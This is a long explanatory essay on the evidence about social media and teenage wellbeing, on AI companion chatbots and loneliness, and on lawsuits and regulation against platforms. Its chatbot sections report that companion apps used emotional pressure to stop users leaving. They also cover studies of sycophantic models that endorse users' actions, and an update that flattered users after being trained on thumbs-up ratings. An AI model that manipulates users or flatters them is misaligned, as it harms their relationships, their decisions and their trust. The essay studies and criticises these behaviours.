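Researchers also dispute the size of the link between digital technology and wellbeing. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, then both at Oxford, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 British and American adolescents. They found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, and concluded that this was too little to justify policy changes. They noted that eating potatoes had a link of similar size. Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues answered that the analysis combined social media with television, and girls with boys, and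 so understated the association where it was strongest.

Even taken at face value, though, 0.4% can be read in two ways. Here is an invented group of 1,000 teenagers:

| | Number | Depressed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Everyone else | 800 | 80 | 10% |

The correlation between heavy use and depression in this group is about 0.06. Its square, the share of variation explained, is 0.4%. Knowing which teenagers were heavy users would therefore hardly help you guess which were depressed, and Orben and Przybylski would be right that other things matter far more. Yet heavy users are 50% more likely than the others to be depressed. If their use is the cause, it accounts for 10 of the 110 cases, or 9%, and a government that could prevent that share of teenage depression would want to know. *The Many Lines of Evidence That Social Media is Not Safe*, published in Haidt's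 newsletter After Babel, makes this argument, estimating that halving heavy use among adolescents could prevent 8.7% of cases with depressive symptoms.

The example also shows a limit on the second reading. Without heavy use, depression in the group would fall from 11% to 10%, a difference far too small to explain why sadness among American students rose from 28% to 37% before the pandemic. In After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*, Haidt and Rausch separate the question of whether social media is safe for children today from the question of whether it caused the rise of the 2010s. A correlation of 0.06 might be enough to conclude that social media isn't safe for children, but it can't support the claim that social media caused the rise.

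Their argument requires harm that comparisons between individuals miss. If everyone's friends stay at home, a girl without a phone is lonely too. She then looks no better off than the girls who scroll, so the correlation shrinks even as the total harm grows. This is the strongest part of their case and the hardest to measure. The European study in the *World Happiness Report* offers some support, since internet use was more harmful in groups where social media was more common. Braghieri and colleagues offer tentative evidence against it. Facebook's arrival at an entire college worsened depression by about as much as quitting individually improved it in the 2018 trial, so most of the harm may have come from people's own use. They warn that the two studies differ too much for a firm conclusion.

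Haidt and Rausch also use the trials to estimate the effect on the whole population. They apply an average gain of 0.22 SD from cutting back to a wellbeing scale with a mean of 51 and an SD of 7, on which scores below 41 suggest clinical depression. If everyone gained 0.22 SD, the share below 41 would fall from about 7.7% to 5.0%, or by roughly a third. The arithmetic is correct, and it shows how a modest shift in the average can matter a great deal at the extreme. But the result depends heavily on the effect chosen. With the 0.06 SD from the large Facebook trial of 2020, the share would fall by only about 11%. Both estimates also assume that people near the threshold gain as much as everyone else, though some of them may have no company other than a group chat.

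The two camps share some evidence, despite the tone of their exchanges. In 2022 Orben, Przybylski and two colleagues found that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for British girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 to 15. Haidt and Rausch now cite these sensitive ages to support their own view. Reviews by scientific bodies haven't settled the matter. Przybylski and Lloyd-Hurwitz compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescents and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

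### What this says about ranking

Almost none of this evidence is about recommender systems. Fast internet brings games, pornography, messaging and homework help as well as feeds. A smartphone can keep a child awake even if the child uses it only for texting.

The college study comes closest to isolating an effect, but it is the effect of social media without a ranked feed. Facebook launched its News Feed in September 2006, the month the staggered expansion ended. Until then, students mostly looked up one another's profiles. If seeing other people's social lives was enough to make students more depressed, switching off a ranking algorithm would not remove that harm.

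The dates also weaken the case that ranking caused these trends. Instagram showed posts in chronological order until 2016, so its ranking can't have caused anything that happened to girls in 2012. TikTok, whose feed depends more on prediction than those of its predecessors, reached most American teenagers after 2018. The steep rise between 2017 and 2019 would fit the theory that ranking is to blame, but the fall since 2021 came when TikTok and its imitators were widely used.

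Some survey results differ by type of platform. In Latin America, Helliwell and colleagues report, people who use platforms built for keeping in touch tend to be happier, while heavy use of platforms with algorithmic feeds is associated with lower life satisfaction. In the Middle East and North Africa, the platforms most closely linked to stress and depression are those used mainly for passive viewing, mostly of images and often from influencers. Critics of engagement ranking would predict both patterns. However, the patterns may also reflect differences between users. People who message their family every evening already have close relationships, whereas some people who spend hours watching strangers may have nobody to write to and might be just as unhappy with a chronological feed.

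## What chatbots and AI companions do to their users' social lives

People with nobody to write to can now write to a chatbot, which will answer at any hour. Bloom hopes this will comfort people who can't find company any other way. Pessimists worry that chatbots will also draw people away from the friends they have.

Companion apps could reduce loneliness in the short term and increase it later. Suppose a man who rings a friend on three lonely evenings a month starts using one. If the app cheers him up on half of his lonely evenings before he reaches for the phone, he will ring a friend only three times every two months. He would report less loneliness if a researcher questioned him after one of these evenings, but a year later, when his friends have stopped ringing back, he might be lonelier than when he began. He might also use the app to work out what to say to an estranged brother, and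 end up with more company. Researchers therefore need to measure both how users feel after a conversation and whom they see months later, but few studies measure both well.

### How many people use chatbots for company

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for company depend heavily on what counts as use. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent American surveys in which 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 12% use them for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 72% said they had used an AI companion, but that includes anyone who had tried one once. Only 13% used one daily, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), though a third had chosen an AI companion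 over a person for a serious conversation.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 25% of American users have turned to AI for emotional support, but that only about 3% of interactions on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude involve it. These figures are compatible. If everyone chatted equally often and that quarter of users sought support in 12% of their conversations, the overall share would be 3% (0.25 × 0.12).

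User counts for companion apps, such as Character.AI's 28 million, may miss most of the people who use AI for company. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who talk to AI for social purposes. Three-quarters named a general-purpose chatbot as their companion, and only a fifth named a dedicated companion app.

Shi and colleagues think many of these people never set out to find a companion. Someone asks a chatbot to help with a tense email, complains about her coworker, and gets a sympathetic reply. The next time she is upset, she may go straight to the chatbot. The researchers compare this to how coworkers become friends, by working together first and confiding later.

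### Why people confide in a machine

De Freitas compares AI companions with other things people become attached to. A pet is usually available and doesn't judge, but it can't understand you when you describe a bad day. A friend can, but may be asleep or think you were in the wrong. A companion app is always available and nearly always sympathetic.

A chatbot may also store details from earlier conversations, so the user doesn't have to explain again who her sister is. This makes the product more useful, and harder to give up, because she would have to start over with another one. When Replika, a popular companion app, removed its erotic role-play feature, its users' posts on Reddit became sadder, and more of them wrote that the companion they knew had gone. OpenAI's switch from GPT-4 to GPT-5 caused a similar but weaker reaction. In a survey that De Freitas describes, Replika users felt closer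 to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships. Those who keep using Replika are presumably the people who like it most, so the survey doesn't measure how attached a typical person would become.

Friends also cause friction. A friend who has listened to you talk about your divorce for an hour may want help moving house on Saturday. Helping is a nuisance, but it gives you a reason to meet, and people who help each other in this way tend to stay friends. Most chatbots ask for no such help. Sycophancy removes another source of friction, because a chatbot that always takes the user's side will not tell her that she owes her sister an apology.

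People who use chatbots may start to find human company hard work. Shi and colleagues argue that each good experience with a chatbot makes people more likely to choose it next time. This is plausible, but good experiences with a therapist could have the same effect, and people who have learned to talk about their feelings with one listener may find it easier with others.

### Relief after a conversation

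The best evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness in the short term comes from experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). Participants rated their loneliness before and after talking to an AI companion, talking to a person, watching YouTube videos or doing nothing. The companion relieved loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than YouTube. Participants had expected the companion to help less than it did.

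In another of the experiments, which lasted a week, the companion still brought relief. But De Freitas explains in his later review that the benefit did not build up from one session to the next. People felt better after a conversation, then needed another one. A painkiller also gives temporary relief, which is a problem only if it keeps the patient from seeing a doctor.

To find out why the conversations helped, the team compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a chatbot that could do only a few tasks. Feeling heard explained more of the relief than how competently the chatbot handled the conversation.

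Participants who rate their loneliness twice in one session may guess that they should report an improvement, so the team also ran a version that asked only afterwards. Participants who used the companion still reported less loneliness than those who didn't. A more serious limitation is that the human in the comparison was a stranger, while pessimists fear that chatbots will replace people the user already knows.

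Li, Folk, Dunn and two colleagues came closer to testing that fear by having people text every day with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen peer. Loneliness fell more among those who texted a person. De Freitas, who reports the result, points out that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have retained anything between sessions. Both differences favoured the human. But being able to meet is part of a human companion's advantage, so a trial that ruled out meeting would be fairer to the chatbot but less realistic.

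### Three to six weeks of daily use

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or play New York Times word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in how they rated their friendships and social lives.

The Replika trial is weak evidence that companions have no effect, because only 155 people finished. By the usual formula, a trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 SD, far larger than the effect of leaving Facebook. The trial does count against the idea that Replika transforms most people's social lives within three weeks, for better or worse.

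One difference was that after one and two weeks, the Replika users expressed a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale against 1.5 for the players. The gap had gone by day 21. If companions isolated people by satisfying their desire for company, we would expect the Replika users to want less of it. But the result is hard to interpret, since they may have wanted more company because the chatbot gave them a taste for it or because it disappointed them.

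Participants who thought of Replika as more humanlike tended to say that it had helped their relationships with friends and family, but they did not tend to score higher on a separate scale of social health. They may have noticed a benefit too subtle for the scale to detect, or people who like a chatbot may rate its effects more favourably.

Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked 130 of the participants whether they had carried on. Of those who had been chatting with Replika, 22% had, compared with 62% of those who had been playing word games. Six of the 65 Replika users (9%) were still using it, against 26 of the 65 players. Most people who try a companion because a researcher asks them to evidently feel no strong need to continue. The result is weaker evidence about people who seek one out. The count also doesn't separate habit from compulsive use, since one of the six remaining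 Replika users might have been trying to stop.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). The trial had no comparison group that went without the chatbot.

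On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less. We can't tell whether the chatbot caused either change, because the study had no group without a chatbot. As Fang and colleagues acknowledge, the season or the holidays could have caused both.

The random assignment does allow fair comparisons between the versions, and these show that, contrary to some expectations, a more humanlike chatbot is not always riskier. For the same amount of use, people who talked to either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed, although the advantage faded among those who used the chatbot longest. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent.

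The finding that attracted most attention was that participants who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. These links were small, and the researchers had not assigned the time at random. Everyone had to use the chatbot for five minutes a day, and participants chose whether to continue. Fang was wary of readers concluding that more use necessarily harms people, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*. Researchers could test whether it does by randomly assigning some people five minutes a day and others thirty.

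Shi and colleagues report a more worrying result from the same trial. At the start and end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Among those assigned impersonal topics, neither changed much. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, this is good evidence that confiding in a chatbot makes people more willing to do so again.

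It is weaker evidence that they will confide in people less, because participants only reported a preference, and Fang and colleagues found no average difference between the topic groups in how much people socialised. The same people scored lower on emotional dependence than those who chose their own topics. A man may decide that ChatGPT is a good place to rehearse a complaint about his boss without depending on it or seeing his friends less.

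*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports better results for Flourish, a wellbeing app with an AI companion, in a six-week trial among students at several institutions. The researchers asked one group to use the app at least twice a week, and on average they used it on 3.5 days. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster in the group with the app. Some of the improvement came from students making friends, so the app can't be credited with all of it. Students' expectations may also explain some of the difference between the groups, because the comparison group had no app.

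| Trial | Use of the chatbot | Comparison | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | One session | A stranger, YouTube or nothing | Fell as much as with a stranger, and more than with YouTube |
| Li and colleagues | Daily texting | Daily texting with a peer | Fell less than with a peer |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Word games | No significant difference |
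| Fang and colleagues | 5 minutes a day for 28 days | Other versions of the chatbot | Fell slightly overall, with no chatbot-free group |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | At least twice a week for 6 weeks | No app | Fell faster with the app |

The relief is clearest when researchers ask straight after a conversation, and harder to find when they ask about life in general. The clearest lasting benefit came from an app that was meant to improve wellbeing. Similarly, in Sahandi and Banks's survey, people with a closer bond to their AI felt much more cared for and connected, but their general loneliness was only weakly related to the bond.

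### The heaviest users

Five or ten minutes a day is little compared with Public Citizen's figure for Character.AI, which was as high as 93 minutes. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's records to study people who use ChatGPT heavily by choice. A separate AI model searched more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection or requests for emotional support, so that no human had to read them. The researchers compared ordinary users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

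Most people in both groups used the chatbot in a neutral or practical way. A small number had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and the power users showed more of these signs. In the team's survey of 4,076 users, power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority in both groups did.

If harm is concentrated in this way, an average can hide it. Suppose a chatbot makes 2% of its users lonelier by one standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest. The average changes by 0.02 standard deviations, which a trial of 981 people would almost certainly miss. Trials this small also can't measure rare benefits, or harms as rare as the teenage suicides behind current lawsuits against chatbot companies. In one study that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves, though we can't know what they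 would have done without it.

The amount of emotional use is also a poor measure of harm. Nguyen and colleagues examined 114 conversations donated by users of Character.AI and Replika, after setting aside pure role-play. Of these, 63.2% contained at least one behaviour that might indicate relying on the chatbot too much, such as repeatedly seeking reassurance, and 10.5% contained signs of actual harm to the user or the user's relationships. The second figure may be too low, because a transcript can't show everything that happens outside the chat. It could also be too high for users in general, since people who donate their conversations to researchers may be unusually attached to their companions.

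Romance is not clearly the most dangerous use of AI companions. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to extract descriptions of companions from 248,830 Reddit posts. Posts about romantic partners more often mentioned strong attachment, while posts about companions acting as coaches or guardians more often mentioned disruption to daily life. Because the posts came from people who had joined forums about AI companions, they are a poor guide to how common these effects are. Still, a regulator who watched only for romantic companions might overlook people who rely too heavily on an AI coach.

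### Lonely people choose companions

Surveys often find that people who use AI companions are lonelier than people who don't. This could be true even if companions reduced loneliness. In an invented example, 200 out of 1,000 people are lonely, and 30% of the lonely people use a companion app but only 5% of the others do. The app then has 100 users, 60 of them lonely. If it cures 10 of them of their loneliness, 50% of users are still lonely, compared with 16% of non-users (140 out of 900). A survey would make the app look harmful even though it had helped.

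Studies that follow the same people over time can compare users who started out equally lonely. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it intensively at the start tended to use it intensively later, to use it more for companionship and to tell it more about themselves. This fits the idea that people drift into deeper relationships with chatbots. Among the 331 who were still using it, the number whose descriptions mentioned companionship rose from 173 to 217.

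The other 108 respondents, about a quarter of the total, had stopped within a year. The figures on companionship exclude them, which makes the drift look stronger than it was for users as a whole.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for displacement. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The researchers multiply the two links to estimate how much of the association between chatbots and wellbeing runs through time with people. For intensity of use, the calculation is roughly:

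−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would therefore have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower through this route. That drop is a third the size of the gain from leaving Facebook for six weeks.

The direction of causation is also uncertain, because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing all at once. A woman who moves to a new city for work might see fewer friends, feel worse, and talk to Character.AI in the evenings. Her answers would fit the displacement theory, although the move caused all three changes. Adjusting for her wellbeing a year earlier wouldn't help, since she was fine then. A better design would measure chatbot use first, time with people some months later, and wellbeing after that. It would also compare each person with her own usual level to remove stable differences such as shyness, but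 it still couldn't remove the effect of the move.

Zhang and colleagues list another longitudinal study, published by Folk and Dunn in 2026, among the research that links companions with worse outcomes such as greater loneliness or less socialising offline. De Freitas thinks the concern that companions replace human contact urgently needs rigorous study. He notes that the strongest studies so far lacked a comparison group without AI.

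People's reasons for using a chatbot may be more informative than the hours they spend on it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment. Those who had used a chatbot every day for social and emotional purposes during the experiment had become more attached to it but no more dependent on it. At the follow-up, people who had earlier expressed strong motives of any kind for using AI, whether to escape, socialise, be entertained or get things done, reported more problematic use. The purposes they used it for explained more of this link than how often they used it, and the risk seemed to come from using AI to manage their feelings.

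The wording of the questions may explain part of that result. The scale for problematic use counts turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is very close to using it to manage one's feelings. The researchers also left out the question about trying to cut down and failing, the one closest to compulsive use, because it overlapped with another questionnaire in the survey. Because they measured problematic use only at the end, they can't tell whether it had grown.

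### Apps that don't want you to leave

Design is easier to study than long-term use because researchers can change it themselves. De Freitas describes an audit of how companions on five major platforms responded when users said goodbye. On all five, the companions sometimes used emotional pressure to keep users talking. One told the user, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another described grabbing the user's wrist to stop him from leaving.

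In experiments with the general public, such messages made people stay longer. De Freitas thinks they work because they appeal to the wish to look after someone. A user who closes the app gives up a source of comfort and seems to abandon somebody in distress. He predicts that people who feel responsible for their companion will withdraw more from their friends. Nobody has tested this prediction yet.

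The audit found that people stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and that the tactics made them more inclined to quit the app. A company that judged the messages by how long people stayed that evening would keep them, but, as optimists would expect, it might drop them if it looked at how many people were still subscribing after a year.

Flattery is harder for the market to correct, because people like it. In a 2025 paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the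 answers more highly, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

The "dependence" in the title means this willingness to return, which is much weaker than compulsive use. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions, not whether they apologised. But the experiments show one way chatbots can damage friendships without taking up time people would have spent with friends. They also show why training on human ratings can make the problem worse, since the people who received the worse advice preferred it.

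On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, and users soon posted examples of the chatbot praising terrible ideas and endorsing their anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, it said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also said that the chatbot's memory of past conversations could make the problem worse.

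Giving thumbs-up ratings a bigger share of the reward can be enough to make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one, so a chatbot can learn to flatter users even if nobody at the company wants it to. Similarly, changing the weight of a comment in a feed's ranking score can change which posts rank highest.

In OpenAI's tests before the release, the standard evaluations looked good and the small groups of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later promised to treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

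The company traced the fault to a reward and reversed the update within days, which optimists can cite in their favour, but it did so because the flattery was crude enough for users to mock. If a chatbot were only a little too agreeable, and over several months made its users slightly less likely to ring a friend, it would probably get good ratings and few complaints.

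## Whether companies change course by choice or under pressure

OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT flatter users within days of releasing it, because users disliked the flattery. The decision is harder when users like a product that harms them, since fixing it may cost the company money.

### What an hour is worth

For a service funded by advertising, revenue is roughly:

revenue = users × hours per user × adverts per hour × price per advert

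If viewing hours fall by 10% and nothing else changes, advertising revenue falls by 10%. But advertisers mostly pay for the chance of a sale, and a tired viewer who has already watched dozens of clips probably buys very little. If a company cut only that viewing, its average price per advert might rise and recover part of the loss. The price would have to rise by 11% to recover all of it (1/0.9 = 1.11). Companies can estimate the likely rise from their own data, but outsiders mostly can't.

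A company that charges a flat subscription has a financial reason to prefer shorter conversations, as long as people renew. Suppose a chatbot costs $20 a month and each hour of conversation costs the company 20 cents in computing (invented figures). The company makes $14 from a user who talks for 30 hours and $2 from one who talks for 90. If it adds adverts worth 30 cents an hour, it makes $23 from the 30-hour user and $29 from the 90-hour user. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026 and said it would not optimise for time spent. Adverts make that promise harder to keep, because long conversations can now bring in revenue as well as add to costs.

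Young users are worth more to a company than the advertising revenue they bring in this year, because they may stay for decades. In a 2018 email quoted in the states' lawsuit against Meta, an employee put the lifetime value of a 13-year-old at roughly $270.

Companies whose products cause harm can also lose staff and advertisers. CNBC reported in 2019 that the share of graduates from top universities who accepted Facebook's job offers had fallen from about 85% to between 35% and 55% after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of users' data. Facebook disputed the figures. In July 2020 more than 1,000 advertisers boycotted Facebook over hate speech, yet its revenue that quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier. Facebook had millions of small advertisers, so the boycott did little damage.

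### What the companies' documents record

Lawsuits have made public several cases in which a company weighed a protective change against its effect on use. According to a plaintiffs' brief that TIME reported on in November 2025, Meta's researchers recommended in 2019 that all teenagers' Instagram accounts be private by default, so that adult strangers couldn't easily contact them. The company's growth team calculated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year as a result. At $270 each, those users would be worth about $405 million. Meta made the change for all teenagers in 2024, the year after the states sued.

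TikTok introduced a protective tool for teenagers, a 60-minute daily limit that they could dismiss. In tests, it cut their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal findings that NPR was able to read in 2024 because Kentucky's lawyers had redacted their complaint badly. One project manager wrote that reducing time spent wasn't the goal, and the company planned to judge the tool partly by whether press coverage improved public trust.

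Companies that refuse to change course sometimes give reasons other than engagement. In 2020 Mark Zuckerberg lifted a temporary ban on Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, over the objections of some senior staff. According to the states' complaint, he cited demand for the filters and said he had seen no data showing that they did harm. He later defended the decision in court as a matter of free expression.

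Instagram's decision to let users hide like counts gives the pessimists less support. Leaked documents published by The Wall Street Journal in 2021 show that the company tested hiding the counts and found no change in users' overall wellbeing. It offered the option anyway, after executives argued that parents and the press would approve. A company can therefore adopt a popular reform even when its own tests suggest the reform will do little good.

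Plaintiffs' lawyers chose most of these passages, and Meta accuses them of quoting selectively. The documents are good evidence that companies considered what they would lose by protecting users, but they don't show how often a company accepted such a loss without complaint, as Facebook did in 2018 when it gave up 50 million hours of use a day.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. An American law, Section 230, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers sued over the design of the platforms, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations.

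The argument borrows from product law. A carmaker can be liable for a fuel tank that explodes in a minor collision, even if another driver caused the collision. In the strictest version of product law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without having been careless. The Los Angeles judge had rejected that version for these cases, so the trial was about negligence. Jurors had to decide whether the companies had been careless in their design or warnings, and whether this was a substantial factor in the woman's illness. According to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, the jury found the companies negligent.

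The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people. Meta's lawyers blamed the woman's troubles on her family life, and Google said that YouTube was a streaming service rather than a social network. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

Meta takes in $6 million about every 16 minutes, based on the 2025 revenue of $201 billion reported in The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The $6 million verdict matters to Meta because thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. If 3,000 of them each cost $6 million, the total would be $18 billion.

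Since then, the companies have mostly avoided juries by settling. The second Los Angeles trial was due to hear the claims of two teenagers, who had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with one of them days before the trial and with the other after jury selection had begun, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*. Snap, which owns Snapchat, was the last defendant, and its settlement ended the trial in November. Its chief executive had been expected to testify. The next test trials should begin in March 2027, according to Cybernews' *Snap settles teen harm lawsuit over Snapchat’s addictive features*.

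### Whether design can be separated from speech

In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick objects to the verdict, though he calls Meta a terrible company. He asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same autoplay and infinite scroll where every video shows paint drying. He argues that nobody would be addicted, so the harm comes from the content, which Section 230 covers.

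The example shows that design does nothing without content, but it doesn't follow that design does nothing. Suppose people watch for this long (invented figures):

| | Autoplay off | Autoplay on |
|---|---|---|
| Paint drying | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Prank clips | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |

Autoplay adds 20 minutes to the time spent watching the prank clips, and the company could eliminate that extra time by turning autoplay off, without removing any clips. A court could ask whether the company was careless to add that time.

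Masnick's argument is stronger when applied to ranking. He quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who argues that a platform's decisions about how to present other people's posts are a publisher's editorial decisions. A newspaper decides what goes on its front page, and few people would want a jury to award damages because the front page was too absorbing. Masnick also fears for small websites. Even sorting a forum's posts by date is a design choice, so a small forum could be sued over it and might be unable to afford the case, even if it would win.

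In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of posts under its own standards as protected expression, but declined to decide whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. A feed trained purely on clicks might therefore receive less protection than one whose engineers had chosen values to promote, though most feeds do some of both.

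Meta also relied on Section 230 in the states' case, but a federal appeals court dismissed its appeal days before the trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta’s Attempt* (2026). Higher courts could still accept the free-speech objection in other cases.

### What a verdict can prove

The Los Angeles jury heard about one person, and there was no way to observe how her adolescence would have gone without Instagram. The jury only had to find that her claims were more likely true than not, and a substantial factor doesn't legally have to be the main cause.

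A verdict about one person can differ from a finding about a population. Suppose 15% of heavy users are depressed, compared with 10% of other people, and heavy use causes the whole difference. Of every 15 depressed heavy users, 10 would have been depressed anyway, so if we pick one at random, there is a one in three chance that heavy use caused her depression. With no other evidence, she should lose her case, even though heavy use would be making a great many people ill. A plaintiff with unusually clear medical records could also deserve to win even if the average effect on users were close to zero.

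Settlements are even weaker evidence. A company that saw a 20% chance of losing $100 billion would have an expected loss of $20 billion, so it might sensibly pay $17 billion to settle even if it was certain that it had harmed nobody.

### What Meta agreed to change

On 26 August 2026, eight days after a trial began in Oakland, Meta agreed to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The judge approved the agreement the same day, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). Zuckerberg had been expected to testify, but the settlement meant he did not have to.

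The main terms for users under 18 appear in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026):

| | Terms | If other platforms agree to similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. during the school year | No change listed |
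| Likes and reactions | Counts hidden | No change listed |
| Cosmetic-surgery filters | Banned | No change listed |
| Feed | Option without personalisation | No change listed |

Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the night-time block. Meta must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, do more to detect children who lie about their age, and give an independent auditor wide access to the company.

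The two-hour limit may affect fewer teenagers than it seems to. In a 2023 Gallup survey, American teenagers spent an average of 0.9 hours a day on Instagram. The limit would mainly restrict the heaviest users, who may need it most. A teenager who wants to stop after 30 minutes but regularly stays for 90 would never reach it.

The agreement also leaves the ranking largely unchanged. Teenagers can choose a feed without personalisation, but Vendrov and Nixon observe that almost nobody uses Facebook's detailed settings, which suggests that few will. Meta can still train the default feed to maximise engagement within the permitted two hours.

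Meta will pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years (some press reports say $18 billion). That averages at most $1.7 billion a year, or about three days of its 2025 revenue. According to News From The States, about 30% of the money, or $5.3 billion, depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar restrictions and each paying the states about $5.3 billion. The Korea Times reports instead that the two companies would pay $5.3 billion between them.

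In CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion*, Meta argues that the protections will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. Meta has an obvious interest in restricting its competitors, but the argument is sound. In the 2020 deactivation trial, people who left Instagram spent all the freed time on other apps, and a teenager who reaches her limit can do the same.

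The condition addresses the competitive trap that Harris described to the Senate, because Meta has to accept the one-hour limit only if its rivals do too. The states have a $5.3 billion incentive to press those rivals to accept it.

New Mexico, Texas and Florida stayed out of the agreement. New Mexico won $942 million from Meta in 2026 over child sexual exploitation and misleading claims about safety. Common Dreams' *'Historic Day'* reports that this consists of $375 million in civil penalties and $567 million that a judge added in August. A $25 billion penalty ordered in October comes from a separate case about data privacy and other misleading statements. It has no direct bearing on addictive design, and Meta says it will appeal, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion in Facebook privacy case* (2026).

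### Rules in Europe and the American states

European regulators can act before an injured person sues. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to users' mental wellbeing and to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, which for Meta would be about $12 billion.

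The Commission's quickest success involved a scheme officially open only to adults. In spring 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos with points they could exchange for vouchers. TikTok suspended the scheme within days of a threat from the Commission, and by August had made a binding commitment to withdraw it throughout the EU. But the scheme was new, so giving it up was a much smaller sacrifice for TikTok than redesigning its main feed would be.

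In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the law. It suggested that TikTok add effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender. TikTok rejected the finding. The Commission has also been investigating Facebook and Instagram over similar concerns since 2024, and has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act that would cover addictive design more broadly. In a non-binding vote in 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media.

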